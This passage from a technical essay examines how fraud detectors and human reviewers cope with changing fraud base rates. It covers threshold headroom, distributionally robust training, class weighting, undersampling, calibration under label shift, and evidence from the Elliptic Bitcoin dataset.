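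It is less certain that fraud reviewers behave this way, because looking for a tumour in an image is quite different from phoning a cardholder about a purchase. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a closer case, in which Sawyer and Hancock asked three groups to pick out malicious emails that made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the total. The review concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

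Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every case whether they had been right. In some tasks where people judge one item at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and they start to put more and more doubtful cases in the rare category. A fraud reviewer who phones the cardholder gets feedback at once, so the usual effect is more likely. There is much less evidence about surges, since Caruso and colleagues included no condition in which more than 60% of cases had a target.

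Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly disappointed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried helped. It involved giving people short bursts of cases with many targets and telling them how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known positives to the normal work was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case. Known positives may still be worth adding to measure how much reviewers miss, as Evans and colleagues suggest, because the company would otherwise have to guess.

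### Stating the headroom

The company can work out its headroom in five steps:

1. Write down the range of base rates that the system should withstand, and why. Here it is 0.02% to 2%.
2. Set limits on loss and workload. Suppose the company accepts at most 8,000 alerts a day, a precision of at least 10% and a cost of at most 30 per 1,000 payments.
3. Measure recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and calculate the base rate at which each limit breaks.
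4. Repeat the calculation with a somewhat worse false-positive rate and with the reviewers' misses included.
5. For each limit that breaks inside the range, decide in advance what will change, who will change it and when it will change back.

The third step gives these results:

| Limit | Usual threshold (2.58) | Minimax-regret threshold (2.23) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 8,000 alerts a day | holds up to 0.38% | never holds |
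| Precision of at least 10% | holds from 0.07% | holds from 0.16% |
| Cost of at most 30 per 1,000 payments | holds up to 0.50% | holds up to 0.59% |

With its usual threshold, the company has headroom for fraud rates from 0.07% to 0.38%, or from about a third of the ordinary rate to nearly twice the ordinary rate. The minimax-regret threshold has no headroom, because its false alarms alone exceed the limit of 8,000 alerts a day even if there is no fraud. If the false-positive rate drifted from 0.5% to 0.6%, the usual threshold would reach that limit at a fraud rate of 0.25% rather than 0.38%. Staying within the alert limit up to a fraud rate of 2% would take capacity for 20,900 reviews a day, and the company would still exceed its cost limit at 0.50%.

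## Can a model be trained for the worst base rate?

The thresholds in the last section are all for a detector that the company has already trained. The company could also train the model to handle a range of base rates. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, where the loss measures how wrong each score is. Distributionally robust training minimises the highest average loss that any class mix within a chosen range could produce.

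Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, set this up as a contest between the model and an adversary, a second calculation that looks for the most damaging class mix:

min over θ, max over π of Σ π(y) · L(y, θ), subject to KL(π, p) ≤ δ.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(y, θ) is the average loss on class y, p(y) is that class's share of the training data, and π(y) is the share the adversary gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, p) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/p(y)), measures how far the adversary's mix is from the training mix. The radius, δ, is the largest divergence allowed. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. With no limit, the adversary can put all the weight on the class with the highest loss.

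When positives are rare, even a small radius covers a wide range of base rates. For the payment company, a radius of 0.028 covers every base rate from zero to the surge's 2%, and a radius of 0.1 reaches about 4.6%. With only two classes, an adversary adds little, because frauds are harder to score correctly than honest payments and the worst mix is therefore always the one with the most fraud. Robust training for base rates up to 2% then amounts to weighting each fraud by 10 and each honest payment by 0.98, the same weights that simulated the surge in testing. An adversary is more useful with hundreds of classes, where nobody knows in advance which mix is worst.

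### How the model and the adversary take turns

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, AdvShift, starts with equal weights for all classes and then repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of training cases, multiply each case's loss by π(y)/p(y), and update the model as usual.
2. Use the batch to estimate the updated model's loss on each class, capping high values so that one unlucky batch doesn't have too much influence.
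3. Multiply each class's weight by e raised to the power of its loss times a step size, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. If the old weights were outside the radius, first pull them back towards the training shares.

The pull replaces each weight with the geometric mean of that weight and the class's training share. Calculating the nearest permitted mix exactly would be too slow, because it took over a minute per step with 1,000 classes, or about ten weeks for a full training run.

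The second step would be difficult for fraud because a batch of 128 randomly drawn payments has a 77% chance of containing none. When a batch contains one fraud, the estimated loss for the whole class jumps to about four times the loss on that payment, before any cap. The company would need larger batches or batches with extra frauds.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvShift on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An ordinary network misclassified about 24% of images overall but about 80% in some classes. For each model, they searched for the class mix that produced the highest error within a given distance of the original mix. AdvShift lowered this worst-case error by about 2.5 percentage points on new images and about 8 points on the training images. It also beat equal class weighting, an earlier worst-class method, and training with the adversary's final weights held fixed from the start. On CIFAR-100,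 it also beat ordinary training, but the earlier worst-class method did about as well as AdvShift at large shifts.

A radius of 0.1 worked best on ImageNet. Smaller radii helped less, and larger ones made training unstable. The radius didn't match the range over which the model was robust, even on the training images. So the company couldn't rely on setting δ to 0.028 for protection up to a base rate of 2%.

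### Scaling the outputs of an ordinary model

There is a good argument against retraining at all. Under label shift, a model that gives accurate likelihood ratios needs only a new threshold.

*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best scores under the robust objective are the ordinary probabilities after the usual correction, which multiplies each class's probability by a single number. If the payment company's likelihood ratios are accurate, a perfect robust model for base rates from 0.02% to 2% would therefore flag the same payments as the existing detector does at its minimax-cost threshold of 1.91.

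Wei and colleagues' method, DROPS, rescales a trained model's class probabilities without retraining it. It uses held-out labelled data to find the classes with the highest loss, increases the multipliers on their probabilities, and repeats. A radius limits how far the assumed class mix can be from a target mix. They prove that the result gets close to the best robust classifier if the held-out set is large and the original probabilities are accurate. Rescaling can't fix a model that is bad at telling two classes apart.

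The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with training images removed so that the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. The table gives accuracy on new images. "Simple correction" means adjusting an ordinary model's outputs for equal class shares, without an adversary.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average over classes | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, average over classes | CIFAR-100, worst class |
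|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvShift | 69.4% | 44.7% | 38.4% | 2.1% |
| Simple correction | 77.9% | 63.2% | 43.7% | 3.4% |
| DROPS | 80.2% | 71.6% | 43.2% | 8.6% |

Both ways of adjusting the outputs beat robust training, and on CIFAR-10 the simple correction provided most of the gain. This agrees with the earlier comparison by Sipka and colleagues, in which corrected outputs beat retrained networks. But DROPS had the advantage of a balanced held-out set that came from a tenth of the original data, and so had about ten times as many images of the rarest class as the training set did. A fraud team with that many extra examples of fraud would probably do better to train on them.

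Wei and colleagues also report how much robustness reduces accuracy at the original mix, for two sets of photographs with two classes each. They divided each class into groups by a second attribute, such as whether a waterbird appears against water or land, and measured accuracy on the worst group. With two classes, DROPS has only one number to set, a threshold.

| Method | Waterbirds, original mix | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, original mix | CelebA, worst group |
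|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 70.7% | 95.3% | 44.9% |
| DROPS | 98.0% | 77.1% | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| Robust training on groups | 93.0% | 89.9% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, robust training beat the moved threshold on both measures. Retraining helped here in a way that moving the threshold couldn't, because these tests change the mix of groups inside each class, which isn't label shift. An ordinary model can learn to classify a bird by the background, and moving the threshold doesn't change which features the model relies on.

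### Deep minimax classifiers

Choi and Seo's minimax method aims to raise accuracy on the worst class as far as possible, with no radius. Unlike AdvShift, it doesn't multiply the losses by class weights. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which brings the loss so close to zero that weighting it makes little difference. The method instead adds a constant to each class's output during training, so that the network has to favour the important classes by a wider margin.

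Second, their adversary depends only on which classes are worst. The method checks this on a held-out fifth of the training data and moves the target mix 1% of the way towards those classes. In their example, 16 cases per class are enough to identify the worst class with an error rate below 1%, though far too few to measure its loss accurately. A final stage trains on all the data with the target mix fixed.

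In one test, they made five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes nearly as rare as fraud. They kept only 1% of the images in those five, so each of these classes made up about 0.2% of the training data.

| Method | Worst class | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| Class weighting | 6.1% | 58.2% |
| Older minimax method with class weights | 27.4% | 64.5% |
| Constants set from the class shares | 41.7% | 72.2% |
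| Choi and Seo's minimax method | 51.5% | 65.9% |

Their method had the highest worst-class accuracy of eleven methods in seven of eight settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than with constants set from the class shares (the fourth row of the table). The older minimax method did much worse, and its average accuracy fell to 9% in one CIFAR-100 setting.

The loss at the training mix is much larger than these averages suggest. Choi and Seo don't report it, but it can be calculated from the accuracies they give for each class. Compared with ordinary training, one run of their method raised average accuracy on the rare classes from 17% to 64% and lowered it on the common ones from 96% to 69%. Because the common classes have 100 times as many images, accuracy at the training mix fell from about 95% to 69%. That trade-off could be reasonable if every class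 matters equally, but it would be unacceptable for the payment company, where a rise of one percentage point in the false-positive rate adds about 10,000 false alarms a day.

The rare classes in this test had only 50 training images each. Fraud is just as rare at the company, but with 2,000 frauds a day the company doesn't have the same shortage of data. The large gains in worst-class accuracy are therefore better evidence about a new kind of fraud with a few dozen known cases than about ordinary fraud.

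### Undersampling and class weighting

Undersampling the negatives looks wasteful, but Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove that in one setting no method can do much better. There are two classes and one feature between 0 and 1, the density of each class changes only gradually along the feature, and the test data are balanced. For any training method, there is some problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

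1 / (600 · n^(1/3)),

where n is the number of minority cases in the training data. The number of majority cases doesn't appear. Even with unlimited honest payments, a learner that has seen few frauds can't tell where frauds are the more likely class.

They then show that a simple method does nearly as well as this limit allows. It undersamples, divides the feature's range into about n^(1/3) bins, and predicts the more common class in each bin. Its excess error is at most a constant divided by n^(1/3). Eight times as many frauds halves both bounds.

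"Optimal" here means optimal up to constant factors, which can matter a great deal in practice. On imbalanced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, undersampling reached 84.6% and 53.1% accuracy, while the best methods reached 87.8% and 59.5%. The dependence on minority data seems better supported. Chatterji and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images. Adding dog images raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding cat images had little or no effect.

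The balanced test mix also limits how far the theorem applies to fraud. With a missed fraud costing 25 times as much as a false alarm, the two classes matter equally at a base rate of 1 in 26, or 3.8%, which is higher than the rate during the surge. On an ordinary day, the company needs a threshold that flags only 0.5% of honest payments. If it balanced a day's data by keeping 2,000 honest payments, only about 10 would be above that threshold. Undersampling would throw away most of the information about the false alarms that fill the review queue, and the company would still have to correct the probabilities afterwards.

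Class weighting keeps all the data, but it can have almost no effect on large networks. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a broad family of weighting methods, including robust training, ends up with nearly the same model as ordinary training (the "ERM" of the title) when the model has many more parameters than training cases. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result and explains it with a linear model. Each training step adds some combination of the training cases' features to the model's parameters. If the model starts from zero, only one set of parameters built this way fits every case exactly, so the weights affect the steps training takes but not the parameters it ends with. Deleting cases does change the final parameters, which is one reason undersampling can work where weighting fails.

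The result requires the training loss to reach zero. A fraud model trained on millions of overlapping payments may never reach zero loss, so class weights can still have an effect, though they may only shift its scores. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) objects that ordinary training on imbalanced data leads to an operating point with a high miss or false-alarm rate. But that problem comes from the threshold, which the company can move without retraining.

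### Tests on two-class tables

The image results are hard to apply to fraud, where the data are tables with two classes and companies often use decision trees. The closest test of robust training is *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), which compares 19 methods on 15 real two-class tasks, such as predicting loan repayment or death in intensive care. In each task, the training and test data come from different groups of people. The methods include Zhang and colleagues' adversarial training and a version of robust training that protects the worse of the two classes.

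No method consistently beat the ordinary ones, which included boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Accuracy fell most where the base rate changed most, and the two methods designed for label shift didn't close the gap. Methods designed for other nearby changes in the data narrowed the gap but also lowered accuracy on the original population.

This counts against robust training as a default, though it isn't a clean test of label shift, because the features also changed and accuracy can vary with the base rate even for an ideal detector. Gardner and colleagues applied the robust methods only to neural networks, so the comparison with trees partly reflects the type of model.

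*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026), a newer comparison, tests the simpler methods on 45 two-class tasks: threshold tuning, class weighting and SMOTE, which adds artificial positives. The table gives the average change in F1 compared with an ordinary model at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Tuned threshold only | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
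| Boosted trees | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

SMOTE has the higher average, but all of its advantage comes from the neural network. For the other three models, moving the threshold alone worked at least as well as also changing the training data. Class weighting with a tuned threshold gained 0.055 on average for those three, compared with 0.067 for tuning the threshold alone. *Balancing the Scales* (2024), which compared the same three remedies on many datasets, also found threshold tuning the most consistent, though no method was best in every case.

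Musayev also used a public set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The best model was a random forest with no adjustment, which had an F1 of 0.86. Class weighting lowered this by 0.017 and SMOTE by 0.023. Boosted trees had an F1 of 0.59. Tuning the threshold raised it to only about 0.65, but adding SMOTE raised it to 0.84. SMOTE also raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.79 to 0.97, which no change of threshold can do. The original boosted model had evidently trained badly, and the extra positives corrected this. Switching to the random forest would still have worked slightly better.

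These results are only indirect evidence about a changing base rate. Musayev simulated 30 of the 45 tasks, scored the methods by F1 without costs, and tested every model at roughly the base rate it was trained on.

### When a fraud team should try it

Retraining can still help a detector whose likelihood ratios are wrong because the model is too simple. Such a model can't fit the whole range of scores well, and class weights influence where it fits best. A logistic regression is most sensitive to cases whose weighted odds are close to even. Without weights, those are payments with about a 50% chance of fraud, far above the company's threshold. Weighting each fraud by 25 makes the model most sensitive at a probability of about 1/26, and weighting it by 255 lowers that to about 0.004, the best threshold for the surge. A more flexible model might remove the problem.

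A shortage of frauds is another reason to consider training for the worst base rate, since Choi and Seo's method gained most under such a shortage. But the results of Chatterji and colleagues suggest that finding more labelled frauds would help more than any training method.

A fixed threshold, perhaps one built into a supplier's software, is a weaker reason to train for the worst base rate than it seems. A company that can replace the model can usually add a constant to the old model's output instead, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

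None of the comparisons from 2025 and 2026 settles how often retraining helps. That would take a two-class test, with positives at around 0.2%, that compares a robustly trained model with an ordinary one using a minimax threshold over a range of base rates. The payment company could run this test on its own held-out data. Its best thresholds for base rates from 0.02% to 2% have false-positive rates of about 0.06% to 2.8%. If the robust model's recall is no higher than the old model's at any false-positive rate in that range, the company can keep the old model and move the threshold.

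## Does tight calibration make a detector fragile?

Calibrated scores match observed frequencies at only one base rate, and the proof is short. This doesn't imply that calibrating a fraud detector more carefully makes it perform worse when fraud becomes more or less common. In a few situations, though, a closer fit to the usual conditions does make performance worse when conditions change.

### One score cannot fit two base rates

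Suppose scores are calibrated at both the old and new base rates, the change is a label shift, and the odds factor r isn't 1.

1. Calibration at the old rate means that payments with score s have odds of fraud of s / (1 − s).
2. Label shift multiplies those odds by r, so at the new rate they are r · s / (1 − s).
3. Calibration at the new rate then requires s / (1 − s) = r · s / (1 − s), which is possible only if s is 0 or 1.

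A calibrated detector that gives only scores of 0 and 1 never makes a mistake, so it stays calibrated when the base rate changes. Any other calibrated detector loses its calibration, even a useless one that scores every payment 0.002. In the surge, the gap between the score and the actual probability of fraud is widest for a payment scored 0.24, which has a 76% chance of being fraudulent.

### Why calibration helps after a shift

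The usual correction multiplies the odds by r, so it gives the right answer only if the original odds were right. Suppose the payment company's scores were loosely calibrated, with all the odds twice as high as they should be. Without correction, the odds in the surge would be about five times too low, compared with ten times too low for well-calibrated scores. But they would be twice too high on ordinary days and twenty times too high in the lull. Doubling all the odds in this way is equivalent to calibrating the scores to a different base rate, in this case 0.4%.

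A company can use its threshold to protect against surges instead. It can set the threshold to the minimax-regret value of 0.012, which is the best threshold for a base rate of about 0.67%, and keep its scores accurate for other purposes, such as forecasting losses. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function doesn't change the ranking of payments or the ROC curve, so it can't weaken the detector's ability to tell fraud from honest payments.

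Moreo provides the most direct evidence, from tests of 16 calibration methods on ten tabular datasets with four kinds of classifier. Calibration error generally grew with the distance between the training and test base rates. Expectation-maximisation, which estimates the new base rate and corrects the scores for it, was among the best methods. The table gives the results for the dataset with the rarest positives (2.1% of cases). Each figure is the root-mean-square gap, in percentage points, between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

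| Classifier | Calibrated at the old rate, no correction | Expectation-maximisation | The same, after recalibrating at the old rate | The same, after recalibrating for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37 | 10 | 10 | 49 |
| Naive Bayes | 44 | 18 | 18 | 32 |
| Nearest neighbours | 36 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Neural network | 24 | 9 | 10 | 33 |

Each test sample had only 250 cases, so even perfect scores could show a gap of nearly 10 points by chance. In the last column, a method called LasCal fits the scores to the new data before the correction, and for three of the four classifiers this undid much or all of the benefit. Moreo thinks this is probably because expectation-maximisation needs scores calibrated at the training rate. The extra recalibration at the old rate made no difference on this dataset, but it slightly improved the method's average rank over all the tests,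 and Moreo reports that it seemed to help neural networks.

Correction can also fail badly if the original scores are poor. With naive Bayes on a yeast dataset, correction widened the gap from 34 points to 59, and recalibrating first didn't help.

Low calibration error didn't mean lower accuracy in these tests. The methods with the lowest calibration error also tended to do well on the Brier score, except for LasCal under label shift. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so it penalises poor separation of the classes as well as poor calibration.

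Alsulaimawi found a similar pattern with three ways of training a network. The best-calibrated network had the highest F1 both at the training base rate (0.52, against 0.50 for the worst-calibrated) and when positives were four times as common (0.63 against 0.59). This is weak evidence for the pattern, because the differences are no larger than the variation between runs and the calibration figures come from a different dataset.

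### Features that contain the base rate

The proof above assumes that a payment's score doesn't depend on how common fraud is. That may be false if the detector uses features such as the number of recent frauds at the same merchant. When fraud surges, this count rises for both honest and fraudulent payments, so the change is no longer a pure label shift and the scores rise before anyone corrects them.

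If the count already raises the odds by the full factor of 10.2, the scores need no correction. Correcting them anyway would multiply the original odds by about 104. A payment that scored 0.10 on an ordinary day would then get a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.53. If the count raises the odds only threefold, the correction should multiply them by a further 3.4.

The company can't easily predict which of these will happen. If fraud was steady throughout the training data, the model learned what the count means from differences between merchants and had no examples of it rising everywhere at once. Labels also arrive late, so the count stays low at the start of a surge and high after it ends.

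Here a tighter fit to the old period can make the detector more fragile. The count improves the scores while the base rate is steady, but it makes the effect of a change harder to predict. One remedy is to replace the count with the merchant's share of all recent frauds, which stays about the same if fraud rises equally everywhere. Another is to take old payments, multiply their fraud counts by ten, and measure how much the detector's log odds rise. As a first approximation, the company can subtract that rise from the usual correction of ln r, then check that the corrected scores average the new base rate.

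### Robustness that costs accuracy on ordinary days

Class weighting can prepare a model for a surge, but it does so by making the model's probabilities wrong on ordinary days. If the company trained a flexible model with each fraud weighted by 10 and each honest payment by 0.98, the scores would be calibrated for a base rate of 2%. In the bell-curve model used earlier to choose thresholds, the scores on an ordinary day would add up to nearly four times the true number of frauds, and a payment with a 3.8% chance of being fraudulent would score 0.29. The company could correct this by converting each score to odds and dividing by 10.2. Worst-case training changes the weights as it goes, so there may be no known factor to divide by, in which case the company would have to recalibrate on ordinary data.

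In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, rebalanced to equal numbers of positives and negatives by undersampling, duplicating positives or SMOTE. None of the three methods consistently improved the area under the ROC curve, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. These increases are large, since predicting 10% for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.09 when the base rate is 10%.

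Much of this damage probably comes from the false base rate in the training data, and the analytic correction can remove that part after undersampling. Recalibration doesn't always repair the rest. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes simulations in which some miscalibration remained after recalibration. It also notes that none of the 71 empirical studies it collected reports a calibration measure, so people who rebalance their data may not notice the harm.

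The best evidence for a trade-off comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight image tasks and compared ways of recalibrating them. The methods that calibrated best under shift added pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration images. But on five of the eight datasets, better calibration under shift tended to go with worse calibration on the original kind of data.

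These were mostly changes in the images, such as a new scanner, a new place or a different staining method. Four of the eight also changed the class shares, but none changed only those. A model usually makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images, so a method that lowers its confidence brings its probabilities closer to the truth on those images but makes them too cautious on familiar ones. Lowering confidence makes sense for an unfamiliar scanner because no known factor can correct for it.

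The same hedge would work badly for fraud, because lowering confidence with a temperature of 1.5 would turn a score of 0.002 into 0.016, eight times too high. The trade-off isn't inevitable even for images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging several models improved calibration on both the original and the shifted data, as did starting from large pretrained models.

### Recalibrating on a few recent positives

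A company that wants its scores to follow current conditions might recalibrate them on the latest labelled payments. The number of frauds among those payments limits how precise the recalibration can be. If a random sample contains n frauds and m honest payments, the estimated log odds of fraud are ln(n/m), with a standard error of about √(1/n + 1/m). When fraud is rare, m is much larger than n, so the standard error is roughly 1/√n.

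With 25 frauds, the standard error of the log odds is 0.2, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.39. The true odds could therefore be from 32% below the estimate to 48% above it.

| Frauds in the sample | Standard error of the log odds | True odds divided by estimated odds, 95% interval | Payments to label at a 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.68 to 1.48 | 12,500 |
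| 100 | 0.10 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 50,000 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 200,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 1,000,000 |

In the bell-curve model, a 40% error in the odds would raise the company's ordinary cost only from 15.0 to about 15.3 per 1,000 payments. In a surge, 25 frauds are easily enough to show that an uncorrected detector is wrong by a factor of ten. On an ordinary day, though, recalibrating on so few frauds would mostly replace accurate scores with noisy ones, so the company should recalibrate only if the apparent change is larger than the interval.

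The table applies to adding one constant to all the log odds. More flexible methods need many more positives. One example is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. If the company divided its 25 frauds equally among five score ranges and corrected each range separately, each correction would rest on five frauds, and the odds in that range could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In this case, calibrating more tightly does make the detector worse, because the method fits chance variation in the sample.

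In Alsulaimawi's tests, an automatic correction worked less well when it reacted too fast or too slowly. The method updates its estimate of the base rate after every case, and one setting controls how quickly old cases lose their influence. With positives four times as common as in training, F1 was 0.55 when the estimate drew on the equivalent of about 2,000 cases, 0.63 at about 40 and 0.58 at about nine. The payment company couldn't copy the best setting, because 40 of its payments contain 0.08 frauds on average. It should choose how many payments the estimate draws on by the number of frauds they will contain.

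### Calibration within a band

Most of a detector's scores don't need to be accurate for decisions. Flores and colleagues point out that if the costs and base rate are fixed, a score only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. If the base rate can vary, the score has to be calibrated over the range where the threshold could fall, given the plausible base rates and costs. For the company, that is the range given earlier, about 0.004 to 0.29. Uncertainty about the costs would widen it. For example, if a missed fraud might cost twice as much as the company thinks, the lower end would fall to 0.002.

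In the bell-curve model, about 28,000 of a day's million payments have scores in the band, including about 740 of the 2,000 frauds. The company can therefore ignore poor calibration among the 97% of payments that score below the band, as long as the errors don't push those payments into it. But the company also has fewer frauds to calibrate with, because a sample with 25 frauds would have only about nine in the band. The odds estimated from those nine could be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

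The usual summary of calibration, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, is a poor test when positives are rare. Alsulaimawi recommends getting this gap below 0.05 before relying on likelihood ratios, but a detector that scored every payment 0 would have a gap of only 0.002 and pass.

Alsulaimawi's own formula explains the problem. If the true probability is P and the score is too high by ε, the estimated likelihood ratio is too high by a fraction

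ε / (P · (1 − P − ε)).

An error of 0.004 doubles the likelihood ratio when the true probability is 0.004, but raises it by only 2% when the probability is 0.29. Even for common events, the limit of 0.05 is looser than Alsulaimawi suggests. The paper says this limit keeps the error in the ratio under 15% for probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, but by the formula an error of 0.05 raises the ratio by 22% at a probability of 0.5 and by 59% at 0.1. The company would do better to divide the band into a few ranges and compare the expected and actual numbers of frauds in each.

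A narrow band is enough only if the company uses the scores for nothing else. The threshold for automatic blocking discussed earlier corresponds to an original score of about 0.64, well above the band, and a forecast of total losses uses every score.

### Correcting the scores or fixing the threshold

The choice between a corrected score and a fixed, cautious threshold depends mainly on how well the company can track the base rate. The table compares regret per 1,000 payments in the bell-curve model, assuming label shift and calibrated scores.

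| Rule | Lull (0.02%) | Ordinary day (0.2%) | Surge (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold, never changed | 3.3 | 0 | 44.5 |
| Minimax-regret threshold, never changed | 10.8 | 3.8 | 10.8 |
| Correction, with the odds of fraud estimated at twice their true value | 0.2 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Correction, with the estimate stuck at the lull's rate | 0 | 7.4 | 158 |

The usual threshold is tuned to one period and does badly in the surge, however good the scores are. The minimax-regret threshold limits the damage but raises ordinary costs by about 25%. Correction does better than either over the whole range, even with a rough estimate. It beats the minimax-regret threshold at all three base rates as long as the estimated odds are within a factor of about 2.8 of the truth. A random sample containing half a dozen frauds would usually give an estimate that accurate.

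Godau and colleagues also found that correction works with rough estimates. When they repeated their experiments on medical images with random errors in the assumed class shares, the recalibrated networks stayed well calibrated. But they never let an assumed share fall below about 1%, which is five times the company's ordinary fraud rate, so they didn't test the large relative errors that are likely when positives are very rare.

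The last row of the table is the best argument for a fixed threshold. A correction that uses a badly wrong estimate can do more than three times as much harm in a surge as no correction. A fixed threshold can't fail in this way, and it needs no monitoring. It is the better choice when a surge would be over before anyone could measure it and approve a change, when a supplier's software doesn't allow changes, or when the only available estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of three. It may also be better when the features have changed along with the base rate, although recall and the false-positive rate may then change too, which would change the limit on regret.

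The company can also combine the two approaches. It can correct its scores while the base-rate estimate is recent and agrees with a second source, such as a sample of confirmed frauds, and use the minimax-regret threshold when the estimate is missing or the sources disagree. It still needs calibrated scores, because a threshold of 0.012 gives the intended protection only if a score of 0.012 means a 1.2% chance of fraud at the base rate used for calibration.

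## What if the positives themselves change along with their number?

Most of the methods so far assume label shift, in which fraud becomes more or less common but looks the same as before. A surge often breaks that assumption, because fraud tends to rise when criminals find a new scheme that works, and that scheme can leave different traces in the payment data. Recall then changes along with the base rate.

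### Checking whether recall has stayed the same

Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold don't change. If either one changes by more than sampling error, something other than the base rate has changed too. To check, the company leaves the model and threshold alone, waits for labels, and compares recall in the old and new periods. The standard error of the difference is

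√(R · (1 − R) · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)),

where R is recall over both periods together, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of frauds in each. A gap of more than about two standard errors is good evidence against label shift. The same formula works for the false-positive rate, with honest payments in place of frauds.

Suppose the company measured its 80% recall on many thousands of old frauds. With 100 new frauds, a recall anywhere from 72% to 88% would be consistent with no change. The company needs about 140 new frauds to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 70%. Passing the check doesn't prove label shift, since worse recall on one kind of fraud can cancel out better recall on another.

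Recall is hard to measure quickly because it depends on the frauds the detector missed, and the company may not hear about those for months. The company can do a quicker, partial check using frauds that investigators have already confirmed. In the bell-curve model, 80% of frauds score above the usual threshold and 39% score above 0.64, the threshold for automatic blocking, so about 49% of confirmed frauds should score above 0.64 at any base rate. If investigators confirm 80 frauds on the first morning of a surge, about 39 should score that high, and the number would rarely fall below 30 by chance. If only 20 do, the new frauds don't look like the old ones. The check works only if investigators review every alert or a random sample of them, and it can't detect a kind of fraud that the detector never flags.

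### The Elliptic Bitcoin data

Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Elliptic had labelled 4,545 illicit, such as payments to scams and ransomware gangs, and 42,019 licit. The rest have no label. The data are divided into 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. Researchers usually train on the first 34 steps and test on the other 15.

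The illicit share of labelled transactions averaged 11.6% in training, fell sharply during the test period and then recovered. Maganti (2026) calls this a textbook prior shift, also called label shift, in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*. If that were right, each detector's recall would have stayed about the same throughout.

The table gives the recall of one of Maganti's models, a neural network that also uses the links between transactions. The last column is for a random forest, and adds up results from *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network* (Elmougy and Liu, 2023). The paper lists which models caught 1,055 of the 1,083 illicit transactions in the test period.

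| Step | Illicit share | Recall, graph network | Illicit transactions caught, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 11.1% | 0.360 | 186 of 234 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 0.056 | 0 of 24 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 0.013 | 1 of 2 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 0.040 | 0 of 55 |

By step 49 the illicit share was back at its training level, but recall had not recovered. The random forest caught 760 of 887 illicit transactions (86%) in steps 35 to 42, but only 2 of 168 in steps 43 to 49. The illicit transactions after step 42 must have had different features from the earlier ones, so this was not a pure label shift.

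Step 46 is useless as evidence. Elmougy and Liu list two illicit transactions there and Maganti counts three. With three, neither a single run nor an average of ten runs could produce a recall of 0.013. Maganti's counts for the separate steps add up to 14,650 labelled transactions, but the paper gives 16,670 for the same period. The label-shift explanation still fails, because label shift would keep recall constant whatever the exact shares were.

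The base rate explains a small part of the collapse in F1. Elmougy and Liu's overall precision implies a false-positive rate of about 0.13% for the random forest. With that rate and a constant recall of 85%, F1 would have fallen from 0.91 at step 42 to 0.89 at step 43 and 0.75 at step 46. *GuiltyWalker* (2021) tested a similar random forest, and its F1 never rose above 0.25 from step 43 onwards.

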